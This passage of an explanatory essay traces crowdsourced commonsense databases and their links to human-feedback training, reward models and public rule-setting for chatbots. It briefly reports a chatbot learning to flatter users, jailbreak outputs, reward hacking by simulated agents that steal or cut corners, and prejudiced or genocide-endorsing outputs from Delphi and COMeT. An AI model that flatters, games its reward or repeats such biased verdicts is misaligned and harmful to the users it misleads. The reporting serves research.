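Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers at Meta and several universities released in 2025, contains nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. Its designers first surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. People can't express a preference for an answer that no model offers. If both answers to a question about a family quarrel put personal freedom first, a person who puts duty to parents first still has to choose one of them.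 The designers therefore prompted a model to write answers that differed in their values. They also gave some of the same requests to many people, so disagreement is directly visible in the data.

Several training methods try to use such information. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. They trained such a model on a mix of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labelling which were which. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted. When they penalised answers with uncertain scores, the reward model became much less likely to favour the output of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a chatbot's safety training. The method shows where people or instructions disagree, but somebody still has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

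*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with several. If 57 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, then reward models with 57 per cent of the total weight should score A above B. This weighted share is equivalent to Mindpixel's truth value, but it also covers answers that no person has judged. Each reward model can be used to train its own chatbot, but it remains open which chatbot each user should get.

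*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) keeps one chatbot and tries to make its choices proportional to the population's. In the original example, strict proportionality would mean giving answer A about 60 per cent of the time. This is fair to the groups but not much use to an individual, because a user from the minority would get the less suitable answer about 60 per cent of the time, and a user from the majority about 40 per cent.

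A personal reward model avoids this by giving each user the answer that suits them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) assumes that everyone's preferences are different mixtures of the same few basic ones, such as a liking for brevity or for detail. About ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's mixture. In tests with people, the resulting answers beat GPT-4o's default ones 67 per cent of the time. AnalogySpace used the same kind of mathematics to describe thousands of concepts by 50 dimensions, although it was filling gaps in commonsense facts rather than in people's tastes.

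### The case for a single standard

Developers have good reasons not to preserve every disagreement. Many people wrongly believe that bulls hate the colour red, and a chatbot whose answers matched the population's would repeat the mistake as often as people make it. Training a chatbot separately for each user could be worse, because it would repeat the mistake to the very users who already believe it. A chatbot that learns what each user likes to hear could also easily flatter them.

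Some answers affect people other than the user. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour, the neighbour has an interest in the reply but no say in it, and the user's preferences should carry no weight. In such cases, a fixed rule is better than averaging people's preferences or creating a separate context for users who want the answer.

A written standard is also easier to criticise than a set of reward models. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Outsiders can read these documents, object to a rule, and check whether a model follows it. In 2025 OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contentious requests, compared their choices with the Model Spec, and changed some of its wording as a result. The company made the final decisions, but the public could see what they were.

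Annotators who share a single standard can still disagree about how to interpret it. A rule against "harmful" advice leaves as much room for argument as Mindpixel's question about "murder". On pure matters of taste, such as how long an answer is or how many jokes it contains, there is no obvious reason to give everyone the same kind of answer.

The case for one standard is therefore strongest for facts and for harm to others, and weakest for style. Contested moral questions fall in between. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes one approach to them, which is to train a model to set out the range of reasonable views in a single answer. A developer can make that a rule for everyone without imposing one opinion, though somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Mindpixel's contributors could answer McKinstry's question only by pressing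 one of two buttons, but a chatbot trained this way could first point out that much depends on what "murder" means, and then explain why people who agree on the meaning still differ.

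## Goals, moral judgements and prejudice in the data

Mindpixel's question about murder was unusual, because the commonsense projects seldom asked people for moral judgements. They did gather a lot about what people want, and contributors also volunteered opinions and insults. More recent projects have asked people directly what is right or how a machine should behave.

### Goals in Open Mind and ConceptNet

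When Singh sorted Open Mind's 400,000 items in 2002, about 22,000 of them, or 5.5 per cent, were goals, likes and dislikes. A typical one is "People want to be warm." Another 14.4 per cent were scripts and plans, such as "To become less hungry, eat a sandwich". ConceptNet stored what people want under a relation called Desires, and had other relations for the goal behind an action and for events that make someone want something.

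Goals mattered more to the project than a reader might infer from the figure of 5.5 per cent. *The Open Mind Common Sense Project*, an essay published on Writings by Ray Kurzweil, describes common sense as the ability to reason about "our ordinary goals and concerns".

Singh's example of such reasoning was a search engine. Singh had noticed that people new to searching tend to type in their problem, such as "My cat is sick", when a search for a vet would help them more. The program tried to get from one to the other using six stored statements: people care about their pets, the user is a person, a cat is a kind of pet, a cat is a kind of animal, a vet helps sick animals, and a vet is a kind of person. It then reasoned roughly as follows:

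1. People care about their pets and the user is a person, so the user cares about their pets.
2. The user's cat is sick and a cat is a kind of pet, so the user's pet is sick.
3. A vet helps sick pets, and therefore makes them healthy.
4. The user cares about their pets, and therefore wants them to be healthy.
5. The user wants a healthy pet, the pet is sick, and a vet makes sick pets healthy, so the user wants to call a vet.
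6. A vet is a person, so calling one is something the user can actually do. The program searches for "call a veterinarian".

The third step has a small gap. The stored statement is about sick animals, and nothing in the database connects pets in general to animals, but Singh replaces one word with the other in his published chain without comment.

A volunteer could easily have supplied the fact that people care about their pets. But the program also needed rules to get from caring to wanting something, and from wanting it to calling someone, and Singh wrote those for the demonstration. The rules are crude. The one behind the first step applies whatever is said of people in general to the user, so if a contributor had typed "People neglect their pets", the program would have concluded that this user neglects theirs. A wrong guess does little harm in a search engine, because the user can ignore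 the results and search again.

Common Consensus, the game modelled on *Family Feud*, was meant to collect goals more systematically. Henry Lieberman, Dustin Smith and Alea Teeters of MIT described it in 2007. According to MIT Media Lab's *CommonConsensus*, they wanted software that could recognise a user's goal from their actions and work out the steps to achieve it. That requires knowing when and where people pursue a goal, and how long it usually takes.

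The game filled in templates to produce questions such as "What are some things you would use to cook dinner?" Players typed as many answers as they could before time ran out, and each answer scored according to how many other players had given it, so the game checked answers as it collected them. An answer that named a new goal could become the subject of a later question.

An answer is popular in such a game if it makes sense to other people, whether or not they approve of it. If the question were why someone might lie to a friend, "to spare their feelings" would score well even among players who think that lying is always wrong. The test run also collected only about 550 answers, far too few for software that had to plan for everyday life.

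### From what people want to what a machine should do

Nearly everyone would accept that people want to win arguments, but this doesn't show that winning them is good, or that a chatbot should help every user win every argument. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made the general point when he complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining how.

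A second gap separates what is right for a person to do from what a machine should do. Poisoning someone is wrong, yet a chatbot may reasonably explain to a crime novelist how a poison works. A parent may be right to forbid a teenager to see a certain friend, but few people would want a chatbot to do the same.

The kinds of data that people have collected fall at different points along this path:

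| Data | Example | What the contributor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal statement | People want to be warm | What people in general want |
| Moral judgement | It is rude to ignore a phone call | Whether something people do is acceptable |
| Preference comparison | Answer A is better than answer B | Which of two things the machine should have written |
| Vote on a rule | AI should admit when it is unsure | How machines should behave in general |

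In a preference comparison, annotators judge the machine's own conduct, so no rule like Singh's is needed to get from a wish to an action. But the comparison doesn't record the annotator's reasons or how much the developer's instructions determined the choice. A vote on a rule does record a general principle, but someone else has to decide what that principle requires in a particular case.

All four also record what people think, and people can be wrong about morality as well as about facts, such as whether the colour red angers bulls.

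### Prejudice in Open Mind and ConceptNet

"Men should do the laundry" was among the items that scored badly for neutrality in Open Mind's 2002 audit. The word "should" makes it a demand, so it would not have belonged in a database of facts even if every contributor had agreed with it. Other prejudices are harder to spot because they have the same form as facts. ConceptNet came to contain a link from "lawyer" to "dishonest" and another that gave brainwashing as a use for a church.

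Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, tried to measure how common such links were in version 5.7. They listed 329 words for groups of people, defined by gender, religion, profession or origin, and extracted every link containing one of these words, more than 100,000 in all. They turned each link into a sentence and hid the group's name so that it could not affect the result. One program then classified the sentence's sentiment (its emotional tone), and another classified its "regard" (whether it presents the group in a good or bad light).

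The ConceptNet links were positive or negative rather than neutral in 4.5 per cent of cases when measured by sentiment and 3.4 per cent when measured by regard. These figures include flattering statements because the researchers also counted favouritism as a harm. The shares were much higher in GenericsKB, a collection of sentences taken from web pages, at 36.5 per cent for sentiment and 38.6 per cent for regard. Part of the difference is probably because many of ConceptNet's links only connect related words, while a full sentence can more easily express an opinion.

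Results varied widely between groups. In the worst-affected group, 17 per cent of the ConceptNet links showed negative regard. Coverage was also uneven. Groups had more than 300 links on average, with a standard deviation of about 376, and some had thousands while others had almost none.

These percentages are rough. Mehrabi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 3,000 of the ConceptNet statements, and the workers often disagreed with one another (kappa 0.38). When the regard program marked a statement as prejudiced, the workers agreed only 34 per cent of the time. They agreed with the sentiment program 53 per cent of the time, but it missed about three quarters of the statements that they considered prejudiced. Neither program distinguishes stereotypes from unpleasant facts, so a statement that firefighters sometimes die at work could be marked as prejudiced against firefighters.

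Mehrabi and colleagues also tested COMeT, a language model that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet to generate new commonsense statements. Its output included claims that Muslims cause terrorism and that Mexicans cause poverty. About 25 per cent of its statements about religious groups showed negative regard, whereas in ConceptNet itself the share was no higher than 16 per cent for any religious group.

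The comparison exaggerates how much COMeT amplified ConceptNet's prejudices. The researchers took ten completions from the model for each group under each of 34 relations, including "causes". A contributor who can think of nothing that Mexicans cause will leave the line blank, but COMeT had to produce ten answers. It had also been trained on a large collection of books before it was trained on ConceptNet, and may have picked up some of its associations there.

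The researchers retrained COMeT without any of the links that either program had marked as positive or negative, and the result supported that second explanation. The share of its statements with neutral regard rose only from 78.2 to 78.6 per cent. Human raters judged 60.5 per cent of the statements neutral, up from 55.8 per cent, but the share they judged valid fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent. Filtering this broadly also removes harmless knowledge, such as positive statements about teachers.

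### How ConceptNet's maintainers responded

Robyn Speer had come across the problem earlier, while building a program to judge restaurant reviews. It ranked Mexican restaurants lower than their reviews deserved. The program used word vectors learned from the web, where "Mexican" often appears near "illegal" in writing about immigration, so it treated "Mexican" as a criticism.

ConceptNet's 2017 tutorial *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* measures this kind of bias with people's first names. A program trained on lists of positive and negative words scores 153 names that are common among different ethnic groups. The measure of bias is the F-statistic, the variation in scores between the groups divided by the variation within them. It should be about 1 if the groups do not differ. It was 13.0 for GloVe, 15.6 for word2vec, and 3.8 for Numberbatch, ConceptNet's own retrofitted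 vectors. Even with Numberbatch, the groups differed by more than chance would easily explain.

Numberbatch did better partly because its maintainers had corrected it. Following a method from Microsoft researchers, they used crowd workers' opinions to separate appropriate gender distinctions, such as mother and father, from inappropriate ones, such as homemaker and programmer. They found the combination of numbers in the vectors that represented gender and set it to zero for words where the distinction was inappropriate. They had no such opinions for ethnicity and religion, so they reduced ethnic and religious groups' associations with positive and negative words in general.

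The correction therefore relied on a new set of human judgements. Crowd workers decided which parts of the way people used the word "programmer" in the web text a machine should ignore.

Another claim in the tutorial is that "there is no trade-off" between fairness and accuracy, because the program was right about 97.5 per cent of test words with Numberbatch and 94.3 per cent with word2vec. But these vectors differ in many ways besides the correction, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The maintainers compared Numberbatch directly before and after the correction and found that it reduced accuracy on word-relatedness tests by about 1 per cent, a much smaller loss than Mehrabi and colleagues incurred by deleting links.

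Some of the harm did come from volunteers. According to the notes for version 5.5.5, ConceptNet's maintainers removed harmful statements by "disruptive or confused" contributors to Open Mind. They had removed some of these statements before, but a change in how the network stored its terms broke the old filters. Open Mind began collecting statements in 2000, so these entries had lasted for up to 17 years.

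ConceptNet 5.8, released in May 2020, changed how it handled slurs from Wiktionary. A dictionary can define a slur, label it offensive and explain its history, but ConceptNet had kept only a link between the slur and its meaning, as Speer (2021) explains on the project's blog. The link worked in both directions, so someone who looked up an ordinary word for a group of people could get a list of hateful synonyms. The new version used Wiktionary's labels to leave these definitions out, along with a manual list of links to block. Accuracy on the usual tests did not change noticeably.

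Speer could check the results only in English. Mehrabi and colleagues measured the version before this clean-up. They would probably find fewer slurs in ConceptNet 5.8, but Wiktionary's labels would not have removed the link between lawyers and dishonesty.

### Whose values reward models reflect

An RLHF developer cannot block an offensive link by hand, because a reward model has no list of statements to inspect. Researchers have to infer its leanings from the scores it gives. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models' scores on controversial topics with the opinions of different social groups. The models matched several groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Instructing a model to adopt a particular group's viewpoint was not enough to fix this.

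A reward model's biases come partly from the pretrained language model it is built on, not only from the annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every word in each model's vocabulary. Some of the reward models were built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same human comparisons. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

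The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Psychologists call values concerned with relationships "communion" and values concerned with individual achievement "agency". The Gemma reward models' ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama reward models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original Gemma and Llama language models, before any preference training.

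They then trained their own reward models to see how much human data would remove the difference. The difference shrank early in training and then levelled off. With about 100,000 comparisons or more, the Gemma and Llama versions ended up close together, but reward models built from a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a striking gap, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

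Anthropic's 2022 dataset had roughly 160,000 comparisons. A developer with a small dataset may therefore be choosing some of a chatbot's values when choosing which language model to start from. But the evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues did not train chatbots against their reward models, so it is unclear how much a reward model's preference for "Love" or "Freedom" would affect a page of advice from a chatbot.

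Numberbatch had a similar history. Much of its prejudice came from web text rather than from Open Mind's volunteers. In both cases, people carefully collected human contributions and then combined them with text written for other purposes.

Users also notice political leanings in the finished chatbots. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the answers of 24 language models to 30 political questions. On average, both Republicans and Democrats thought most models leaned left. The study measured how the answers looked to readers, so it cannot show whether the leaning came from the annotators, the web text or the companies' instructions.

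### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

In October 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements they had compiled from five existing datasets. Crowd workers had supplied most of the judgements, and many of the situations came from an advice column and from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

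The researchers wanted Delphi's judgements to depend on context. The model classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong.

People who checked Delphi's answers on test questions accepted 92.1 per cent of them. GPT-3, then the best-known language model, scored 52.3 per cent with no examples to follow and more than 80 per cent with 30. These scores measure agreement with crowd workers, so Delphi was good at predicting what such people would think of situations like those in its training data.

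The institute also put Delphi on a public website, where visitors soon tried other kinds of situations. One of Delphi's answers was that they should commit genocide if it made everybody happy. In a comparison of two situations, Delphi rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. The first answer suggests that a pleasant phrase at the end of a question could outweigh the rest of it. The second question has no sensible answer, but Delphi had no way to reject it. The researchers removed the comparison feature and strengthened the model's defences against racist and sexist statements.

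A month after Delphi's release, Zeerak Talat, Hagen Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that better defences would not solve the underlying problem. They said Delphi's makers had gathered descriptions of what some people think and presented the average as a judgement about what is right. They also objected that a model that cannot give reasons or take responsibility is not engaged in ethics. The original Delphi paper gave them some grounds for this criticism by calling the Norm Bank "a moral textbook customized for machines".

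Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2022). They said that Delphi modelled the judgements of American crowd workers, warned against using it for advice, and argued that AI systems already face moral situations whether or not their makers prepare them. They also appealed to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to work from people's considered judgements about particular cases towards general principles, and suggested that later systems might combine judgements like Delphi's with explicit rules.

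The reply deals well with the charge that Delphi claimed moral authority, but its appeal to Rawls is weaker. Rawls wanted judgements from people who were well informed, impartial, aware of their own biases and free from pressure when they thought about the case. Crowd workers paid by the item may not meet that standard. Rawls also wanted principles that people could examine and argue about, but Delphi's training produced only a network's numerical weights.

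The practical argument has held up better. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gets questions about white lies and family quarrels every day, and its developer is making a moral choice even if the chatbot refuses to answer them.

### Asking the public about the rules

Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, a list of principles, and also uses it in training. An AI model applies the principles to choose between answers, replacing some of the human annotators. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what such a list should contain, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI.

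Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's statements and add new ones. They produced 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. This resembles Mindpixel, where contributors also judged one another's entries, but Polis does not simply count the majority. It sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, estimates how likely each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the results:

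consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If everyone in the first group agrees but only 20 per cent of the second group does, the score is 0.20, even if the first group is large enough to give the statement a big overall majority. The organisers kept the statements with high scores. They dropped one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because each divided the groups.

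The method therefore favours principles that hardly anybody objects to, and leaves the contested questions to the company. The scores were also imprecise, because each statement had about 34 votes on average. With two groups of equal size, a group's share could easily be off by 15 or 20 percentage points.

The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. It put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. Some of that difference may be luck, since there was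 only one model of each kind.

In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the public's choices in a project it called collective alignment. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the researchers looked for disagreements between the two rankings. A disagreement pointed to a particular rule, which an ordinary preference comparison does not do, and the participants' explanations helped to show what they thought was wrong with the rule.

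The participants' preferences broadly matched the Model Spec on most requests. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and most of the changes it accepted clarified existing wording. Participants favoured allowing more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected that proposal because of the risk that campaigns would use such content to target people on a large scale.

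## How far the early projects led to human-feedback training

The modern form of RLHF appeared in June 2017, more than eleven years after McKinstry and Singh died. The first place to look for any influence from the commonsense projects is its inventors' list of references.

### What the inventors of RLHF cited

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites about 45 works, none of them about Cyc, Mindpixel, Open Mind Common Sense or ConceptNet. The closest it comes to citing a crowdsourced web project is Picbreeder, a site where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked.

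Christiano and colleagues drew mostly on earlier work on reinforcement learning. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program play a simple game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and picks the move with the highest predicted approval. TAMER therefore had a learned model of human judgement, the central part of RLHF, eight years before Christiano and colleagues' work. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag instead devised a method in which a person judges which of two whole runs of a robot is better, and the program works out a reward that would explain the choices. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach.

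The formula that turns scores into predicted choices came from Bradley and Terry, and psychologists had used similar formulas to study how people choose. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

Christiano and colleagues mainly scaled up the earlier work. Akrour's method had built its reward from a few hand-picked features, whereas they used neural networks. They also cut the runs into clips of one or two seconds, which contractors judged in three to five seconds each. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well on standard tasks as they did with the true reward. With 900 comparisons, the researchers also taught one robot to do backflips in under an hour, a task that had no ready-made reward.

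The timing of the judgements mattered too. In a test with simulated judges, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program playing the video game Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies never ended. In RLHF, people have to keep judging as the program changes. The commonsense projects did not need this, because a fact such as "snow is cold" stays true when the program that uses it improves.

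*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, has a much longer reference list but doesn't cite any of the four projects either. None of the projects' founders wrote either paper.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace RLHF back to 1662 without mentioning any commonsense project. They start with the *Port-Royal Logic*, which advised readers to consider how probable a good or an evil is, as well as how great. From there they follow one line of ideas through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasure and pain to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that a person with sufficiently consistent preferences chooses as if to maximise a single number, utility. They follow another from psychologists' experiments with rewards for animals to the engineers who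 borrowed the word "reinforcement" in the 1960s. Lambert's later book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites some of the same engineers, but it is hardly independent support because Lambert also co-wrote the paper.

This kind of history can show what RLHF resembles more easily than where its inventors got the idea. Researchers don't cite everything they have read, so a missing citation doesn't rule out influence. Marvin Minsky belongs to both histories because he mentored Singh and described machines that learn by reinforcement in his 1954 doctoral thesis. But he wrote the thesis almost half a century before Open Mind, which didn't use reinforcement learning.

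Almost nothing supports the claim that human-feedback training descends directly from the early projects. Open Mind's sentences are free to download, so some may well have ended up by accident in language models' training data, which can cover much of the web. But Open Mind's 700,000 statements, at about seven words each, come to roughly five million words, while GPT-3, the model behind InstructGPT, was trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments.

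### From web volunteers to paid labels

There is a better case that the early projects and human-feedback training share a practice. Amazon built Mechanical Turk for its own chores, such as finding duplicate product pages, and opened it to the public in 2005, so it did not grow out of Open Mind. But some of the first researchers to test it on language saw a connection. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) begins its review of earlier work with volunteer projects: the ESP Game, Verbosity and the Open Mind Initiative. The Open Mind Initiative was Stork's wider programme, which included Singh's site and a project of Chklovski's on words with several meanings.

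Snow and colleagues paid non-experts a total of $25.82 for 21,690 labels on five tasks that experts had already done. At that rate, the roughly $6 that Cyc spent on one assertion would have bought about 5,000 labels, although a label takes far less thought than an assertion.

Ten workers labelled each item. In one task, they rated how much anger, fear, joy and other emotions a newspaper headline expressed. A single worker was less reliable than a single expert, but the average of four workers was typically as good. Two workers were enough for anger or sadness, while even ten fell slightly short for fear. In another task, workers decided which kind of president a passage was about. The majority disagreed with the experts' label in only one of 177 cases. The experts had labelled the Egyptian president, who was planning to visit Libya, as the president of a company, and nine of the ten workers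 correctly rejected that label.

Results like these gave researchers a reason to buy labels in bulk. The builders of ImageNet, the image collection behind the neural-network boom of the 2010s, used nearly 50,000 Mechanical Turk workers to sort the pictures. By 2017 careless workers were a common problem. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, so their model never gave a choice a probability above 95 per cent. In 2022 Anthropic collected many of its comparisons through Mechanical Turk.

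So a line of practice connects web volunteers to RLHF, and some of the people who contributed to it knew about Open Mind. But Open Mind was only one of their examples, and the ESP Game was more famous. These examples all showed that untrained strangers could supply usable data. The method of checking the data came from elsewhere. Snow and colleagues collected ten answers per item, which is closer to Mindpixel's 20 judgements than to anything on Singh's first site, but they don't mention Mindpixel in their review of earlier work.

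### Turning stories into rewards

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, came closest to joining the two traditions. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, cites Lenat's 1995 paper on Cyc and Liu and Singh's on ConceptNet, and starts from the same problem. News reports of bank robberies describe what made each robbery unusual, so a program could read thousands of them without learning what most robberies have in common. Riedl's solution was to ask a crowd for typical stories, in as much detail as the program needs.

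Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, describe Quixote, a system that turns stories from Mechanical Turk workers into a reward:

1. Software groups sentences from different stories that mean the same thing. Each group becomes an event, and the software discards sentences that fit no group.
2. It works out the possible orders of events, which gives a set of plots.
3. It compares word vectors to match each event with an action that the agent, the program in training, can take.
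4. It arranges the plots as a tree that branches wherever they diverge. The agent earns a reward when its action moves it to the next event on a branch.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to collect these rewards.

*Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) gives the reward values for a simpler case, in which an agent has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. An agent rewarded only for bringing the medicine home does best by stealing it, because stealing takes the fewest steps. Under the story-based reward, the agent earns 10 points for each new event, multiplied by the share of stories that include it, and loses a point for every other state. If half of the stories include a trip to the doctor, the trip earns five points. Theft appears in none of the stories, so it earns nothing.

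After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money from the bank and paid. If it could not get a prescription, it bought a weaker medicine. Harrison and Riedl wrote the events and their order by hand for this test, so the result is evidence for the reward but did not test the crowdsourcing.

Quixote used the crowd's stories in a simulated bank robbery with 97 possible actions. Without the stories, a reward for reaching any ending made the police arrive at once and arrest the robber before the robber had taken anything. A reward for escaping with the money made the robber empty the till without speaking to the cashier. Matching events in the stories to actions in the simulation was difficult. Quixote had 2,936 plots to learn from when it accepted loose matches, but only three when it required close ones.

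The tree also stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, a fault that RLHF developers would recognise. Without a record of its progress, an agent rewarded for entering the bank may walk in and out for ever.

Quixote and RLHF both turn a crowd's contributions into a reward and train a program on it. But Quixote's contributors never see what the agent does, and a fixed rule, rather than a learned model of their judgement, converts their stories into points. The rule also assumes that typical behaviour is desirable. Georgia Tech described Quixote as learning to act like a story's protagonist, which is acceptable in a story about visiting a pharmacy but could be harmful in one set in a bank, where the protagonist could be a robber.

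*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) raises another objection, that stories may lack the detail to teach something like driving. Comparisons between video clips work better for this. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 of them to teach a program to keep level with other cars in a racing game, a behaviour that is easy to recognise in a clip but hard to describe in a story.

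The two lines of research cite each other. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), which drew on an American children's comic about a rude boy and a polite one, cites both Christiano's paper and Riedl and Harrison's. The InstructGPT paper cites a 2021 article that Riedl and Harrison wrote with others. A chain of citations therefore connects Cyc and ConceptNet to InstructGPT, but the last citation appears in a single sentence about related work. OpenAI took its method from Christiano's paper, which doesn't mention stories.

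### Why collecting facts lost its purpose

When McKinstry sent Singh a paper on language models in July 2002, he added that the method "just needs to be trained on a corpus of validated propositions". Kushner reports that Singh had earlier called the plan to train a neural network on Mindpixel's data "clearly ridiculous". In his reply to McKinstry about the missing learning component, Singh also called for "some really new ideas in machine learning".

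Language models turned out to be a way to give machines common sense, as McKinstry hoped, and the methods of 2002 were too weak, as Singh thought. But neither seems to have expected that better methods would not need the validated propositions.

*Volunteers Created the Web* (Vanderwende, 2005) came nearer to that. Vanderwende, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed treating everyone who had written a web page as an unwitting contributor to Open Mind. People may not state obvious facts, but they imply them when they mention exceptions. For example, someone who writes that a bat is the only mammal that can truly fly implies that most mammals can't, and someone who writes that a nasty burn "luckily" left no scar implies that burns can leave scars.

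Vanderwende's program looked for such patterns and wrote out the statement each one implied. In a small trial on dictionary definitions, its statements scored 4.83 out of 5 for truth, compared with 4.28 for Open Mind's in the 2002 audit. But the program's statements were less general, and some were useless, such as "Some people stay away." A single judge rated them, and dictionaries contain few falsehoods, so the trial was only weak evidence that text could replace volunteers.

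Open Mind's developers shared Lenat's doubt that it could. Havasi and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that a person who says "I bought groceries" is unlikely to add that they used money.

This is a good objection to a program that looks for statements, but a weaker one to a program that predicts words. A model that predicts "wallet" as the next word in "He got to the till with his groceries and realised he had forgotten his..." must have learned some connection between groceries and paying, though the sentence does not state it. Training on billions of sentences gives a model many chances to learn such connections.

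In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, of Google, showed how to extract such knowledge from language models. They used the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles like Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators. They replaced the ambiguous pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the sentence to which the models gave the higher probability. This gave the right answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-3 reached about 88 per cent in 2020, although some of the puzzles were in its training text.

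Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, followed the same course. When it came out in 2019, people scored above 95 per cent and the best model below 50. GPT-4 scored 95 per cent in 2023. Models took longer to improve on trick questions. On SimpleBench, which hides an everyday fact behind distracting detail, people averaged 84 per cent, while the best model in September 2024 scored 42. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76 per cent in November 2025, and stronger models have followed.

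RLHF contributed little commonsense knowledge. It made InstructGPT worse at HellaSwag and several other tests, though OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. Even with that text, this final stage took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Models in place of contributors

Researchers kept building commonsense collections as language models improved, but they began to generate them with the models. People still wrote ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap, Yejin Choi and colleagues released in 2019. Mechanical Turk workers read descriptions of about 24,000 everyday events, such as one person complimenting another, and wrote likely causes, effects and reactions, producing 877,000 if-then statements.

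In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2022), Peter West, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few examples of this kind and had it write about 6.5 million more. People accepted 78.5 per cent of a sample, compared with 86.8 per cent for statements in the latest version of ATOMIC. They then had people judge about 10,000 of GPT-3's statements, trained a second model to predict those judgments, and used it to discard the statements it rated lowest. The strictest filter left 2.5 million, of which people accepted 96 per cent.

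This second model served as a reward model. Commonsense researchers had arrived at part of RLHF's design five years after RLHF researchers did, so if there was any borrowing, the commonsense researchers borrowed from RLHF.

RLHF's developers were also replacing some human judgements with a model's. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, people still judged which answer was more helpful, but a model judged which was less harmful. Google researchers tested the substitution in 2023 by training one summariser on human comparisons and another on a model's. People preferred the first to an ordinary summariser 73 per cent of the time and the second 71 per cent of the time, and were evenly split between the two. The task was narrow, however, and Lambert and colleagues warned in the same year that machine-made judgements might drift further from people's original preferences.

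For some tasks, developers don't need a judge, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or run code to see whether it works. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way and reported in January 2025 that the model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest had risen from 16 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model partly because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit it.

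Automatic checking is closer to McKinstry's fitness test than RLHF is, because in both a program scores the machine against stored answers. It works better than his yes-or-no questions would have, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a hard calculation. However, it requires answers that nobody disputes, which rules out most advice and nearly all questions of taste.

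### What developers still ask people for

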